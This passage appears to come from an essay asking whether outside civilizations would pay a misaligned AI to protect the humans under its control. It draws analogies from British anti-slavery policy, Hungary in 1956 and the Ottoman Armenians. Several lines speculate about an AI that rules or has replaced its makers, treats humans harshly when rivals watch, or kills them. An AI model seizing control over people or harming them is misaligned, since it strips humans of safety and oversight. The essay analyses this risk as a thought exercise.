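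In Kaufmann and Pape's breakdown, stopping foreigners through the navy, diplomacy and courts took only about 0.05% of Britain's national income. Nearly all the rest of the cost came from Britain's own withdrawal from the slave economy, in which it had been the leading power. For example, British merchants lost the business of carrying slaves and sugar, and consumers paid more for sugar. (The listed items add up to 1.95%, slightly more than the total Kaufmann and Pape give.) Even the 0.05% spent on stopping foreigners is 500 times the share that the patron offered in the example.

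For decades Britain's campaign against the slave trade achieved little. Other countries agreed in principle to end the trade, but most would not let British warships search their vessels, and slavers switched to whichever flag still protected them. Between 1811 and 1850 they shipped an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people over the whole campaign. That equals about 7% of the number shipped in those four decades, though at the peak more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty.

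The navy had more success when it used force against the buyers. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbors and burned slave ships, and Brazil soon began enforcing its own ban. Kaufmann and Pape credit Britain's direct efforts with ending about 80% of the trade.

But Britain was much bolder with weak countries than with strong ones. It searched Portuguese ships without permission from 1839 and Brazilian ships from 1845. When the United States objected to British inspections in 1841, Britain backed down. In 1845, after French protests, it agreed to suspend a treaty that let it search French ships. It also withdrew from Cuban waters in 1858, fearing that the United States might seize the island.

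Outside pressure could also make things worse. In 1840, Britain sent a committed abolitionist to Havana as consul-general to press the Cuban authorities to identify and free illegally imported slaves. Kaufmann and Pape describe the effort as a disaster. After a bloody slave revolt in 1844, the authorities harshly suppressed free black people, and the next year a new law banned searches of plantations for illegal slaves.

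Kaufmann and Pape think Britain persisted mainly because of religion and politics at home, rather than concern for Africans. Most of the committed abolitionists were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England. They believed slavery was part of a wider corruption for which God would punish England, and they wanted to reform their own society. After 1832 they made up about a fifth of the electorate. From 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties in the national vote was usually smaller than that, so either party could lose power by offending them. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance between politicians and moral activists a "saintly logroll". They suspect people almost never care enough about foreigners alone to accept losses this large.

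Their theory comes from a single case, chosen for being so extreme, and they say researchers still have to test it on other cases. But it gives a patron a possible motive that has little to do with humans. A civilization that had once abused its own AIs, or wiped out a weaker species, might rescue humans as part of an effort to reform itself.

Such a patron might hate to pay the AI, but refusing on principle might leave people captive. When Parliament freed the slaves in Britain's colonies in 1833, it gave their owners £20 million in compensation. Most abolitionists objected that nobody could legitimately own another person, but Parliament paid anyway, largely because its members didn't want to weaken property rights. It also made the freed slaves keep working for their former owners as "apprentices", a system that abolitionists needed another five years to end.

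### Hungary in 1956

In October 1956, Hungarians rose up against their communist government and its Soviet backers. On November 1, Prime Minister Imre Nagy took Hungary out of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance, and asked the United Nations to help make the country neutral. Soviet forces attacked three days later and soon crushed the revolt.

According to the National Security Archive (2002), President Eisenhower was deeply upset but had concluded that the United States could do little for the rebels without risking a global war. A Defense Department history published by the National Security Archive (2017) defends his refusal to arm the rebels secretly or threaten Soviet supply routes with tactical nuclear weapons. According to another part of the same history, he had ruled out military action in Eastern Europe early in his presidency, even though he had campaigned on rolling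 back communism.

Torda recounts that the United States offered economic aid and proposed UN resolutions. It also took in many of the roughly 200,000 Hungarians who fled. People who crossed the border could therefore receive far more help than those who stayed. A patron facing an equally strong AI might likewise welcome people whom the AI handed over and do nothing for the rest.

Some Hungarians had expected more help. The National Security Archive's 2002 account says that Radio Free Europe, a CIA-run station, sometimes encouraged the rebels to believe Western help was coming and gave them tactical advice. The Defense Department history argues that the UN did more to raise their hopes by sending an emergency force to the Middle East during the Suez crisis, which was happening at the same time. Either way, the rebels had reason to misjudge what outsiders would do for them.

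The Soviet leaders also feared that the West would see restraint as weakness, especially after Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt, and that the revolt would threaten neighboring communist governments. Similarly, an AI might become harsher with its humans while a rival was watching, even if the rival had no intention of fighting.

### The Ottoman Armenians

The Armenians of the Ottoman Empire had several patrons, and historians disagree about how much harm those patrons did them. In 1878, after Russia had defeated the Ottomans, the great powers of Europe signed the Treaty of Berlin. In Article 61, the Ottoman government promised to carry out reforms in the Armenian provinces, supervised by the powers, and to protect Armenians from attacks by Kurds and Circassians. According to Milwaukee Armenians, a community website, an Armenian delegation came to the negotiations but couldn't take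 part because it didn't represent a country.

The powers also had interests other than protecting subjugated people. The explorer and humanitarian Fridtjof Nansen, in *Armenia and the Near East*, describes a secret agreement in which Britain promised the Ottomans armed support if Russia tried to keep more land than the treaty allowed. In return, the Ottomans promised Britain reforms for the Armenians and let it have Cyprus.

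The powers did little to enforce the promises. They pressed Sultan Abdülhamid II into accepting a new reform plan in 1895, but it was never carried out, according to Davison's *The Armenian Crisis, 1912-1914* (1948). Russia was preoccupied with suppressing its own Armenians, while France, Germany and Austria didn't want to risk breaking up the empire. Massacres between 1894 and 1896 killed at least 100,000 Armenians, according to *The G Word* in the London Review of Books. The historian Margaret Anderson's *A responsibility to protest?* (2015) gives a figure of about 200,000 for the decade after 1889.

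In February 1914, under international pressure, the Ottoman government signed another agreement, which covered seven eastern provinces. The following year it began to deport and kill the Armenians. Ronald Suny, in 1914-1918-online's *Armenian Genocide* (2015), conservatively estimates that 600,000 to 1 million people died in massacres or on forced marches.

Nansen thought that the Armenians would have been better off if Europe had never pleaded their cause, because its criticism and demands humiliated the Ottoman rulers without restraining them. Suny gives this view some support. He points out that Kurds had repeatedly revolted and even collaborated with Russian invaders, yet the government considered Armenians more subversive because European powers promoted their protection and used it to interfere in Ottoman affairs. Bloxham (2005), in *The Great Game of Genocide*, blames the genocide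 on an interaction between the empire's decline, the powers' self-interest and the aims of some Armenian nationalists. Kieser, Polatel and Schmutz (2015), in *Reform or cataclysm?*, argue that the 1914 agreement briefly offered a way for the empire's peoples to live together as equals, but also played a crucial role in the lead-up to the genocide.

Anderson thinks the violence grew out of the sultan's insecurity and a crisis over the empire's legitimacy and identity, which earlier reforms promising equality to non-Muslims had made worse. She disagrees with those who blame European diplomacy, or who say that Western outrage encouraged Armenian militants to provoke massacres in the hope of intervention. Gölbaşı, in *The Official Conceptualization of the anti-Armenian Riots of 1895-1897*, traces the claim of Armenian provocation to Ottoman officials, who used it to excuse the killers and in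 most cases had no convincing evidence that Armenians had attacked first. In *The 1895–1896 Armenian Massacres in the Ottoman Eastern Provinces* (2015), Gölbaşı instead emphasizes the state's security policies and the economic interests of Kurdish chiefs and local Muslim notables.

These historians are partly answering different questions. Ottoman rulers could have come to see Armenians as agents of foreign powers even if hardly any Armenians had provoked anyone, and Gölbaşı also finds that the state increasingly treated them as a threat to the empire's unity. Outside patronage probably increased the danger, though historians can't say by how much. Responsibility for the killing belongs to those who ordered it and carried it out. The powers' promises drew attention to the Armenians, but the Ottoman government had little to fear if it disregarded those promises. Humans under an AI could face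 the same danger if a patron demanded better treatment for them and then lost interest, because by then the AI might suspect them of siding with a rival.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the outsiders gave up | Strength of the other side | Main motive | Say of the people concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East German prisoners | About 3.5 billion marks over 26 years | A smaller state with Soviet backing | Concern for fellow Germans | Lawyers could submit names, but East Germany chose |
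| Helsinki | Acceptance of existing frontiers | A military equal | Stability in Europe as well as human rights | None in the talks, but citizens later used the text |
| Atlantic slave trade | About 5,000 lives and 1.8% of national income a year | Mostly much weaker states | Religious and political reform at home | None |
| Hungary | Economic aid and places for refugees | A nuclear power | Sympathy, which fear of war outweighed | Nagy appealed for help and didn't get it |
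| Ottoman Armenians | Very little | A weak empire, but rival patrons | Strategic interests mixed with sympathy | The powers excluded them in 1878 |

Outsiders did pay to help people under another government's rule, though rarely very much, and they avoided fighting strong opponents. This fits the earlier argument that a patron dealing with an equal is more likely to succeed with offers than with threats. West Germany bought tens of thousands of people out of prison, while the United States, with a far larger military, couldn't protect Hungary.

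However, outside powers didn't always intervene even when the ruling state was weak. The great powers together were much stronger than the Ottoman Empire, but each worried about what the others would gain if the empire collapsed. If several civilizations bordered the AI's territory, they might similarly prefer a weakened AI to a stronger rival, and leave its humans under its control.

None of the people concerned took part in the negotiations. Those who benefited most either had a patron that already wanted to help them or could use a published promise to pressure their own government.

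Ordinary development aid is better evidence than any of these cases that societies will give up a little to help outsiders, and it supplies the spending figures that Christiano's argument lacked. According to Kaufmann and Pape, rich countries gave an average of 0.23% of national income from 1975 to 1996 in aid that recipients didn't have to spend in the donor country. That is more than two billion times the trillionth that Christiano thought most societies would spare. Even if aliens cared a million times less about humans than those countries cared about poor foreigners, they would still give up much more than a trillionth.

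But these five cases are not a fair sample of what happens to oppressed people. Outsiders usually do much less, and historians then have less to write about. Kaufmann and Pape point out that the United States passed up the chance to bomb Auschwitz, and that it withdrew from Somalia after losing eighteen soldiers.

### Where the comparison fails

All the helpers belonged to the same species as the people they helped. West Germans bought the freedom of people who spoke their language and were sometimes their relatives. British abolitionists had less in common with enslaved Africans, but they recognized them as fellow humans. An alien patron would have no such tie, so it might treat humans more the way people treat animals.

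The helpers could also find out fairly quickly what was happening. West German politicians brought lists of names to East Berlin and could see whether those people came out. Britain could send more ships when its patrols failed. A distant patron could adjust its policy this way only for people near the frontier.

Public opinion mattered a great deal in Britain, where nearly 1.5 million people, almost twice the number of voters, signed petitions for emancipation in 1833. An AI that governs or has replaced its makers may not face elections, in which case a small group of sympathizers couldn't make it act. But an AI that cared about humans wouldn't need to win over a reluctant public, and it could stick to a policy for much longer than sixty years.

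The captors also differed from a misaligned AI because they needed their subjects. Cuban and Brazilian planters depended on slaves' labor, and East Germany needed workers and soldiers as well as Western goods. This made them reluctant to let people go, and it also gave them a reason to keep most of them alive. But the labor and taxes of some 2 million Armenians did not save them from genocide once Ottoman leaders had come to see them as a danger to the state. An AI with no use for humans might sell them for very little, if it hadn't already killed them.
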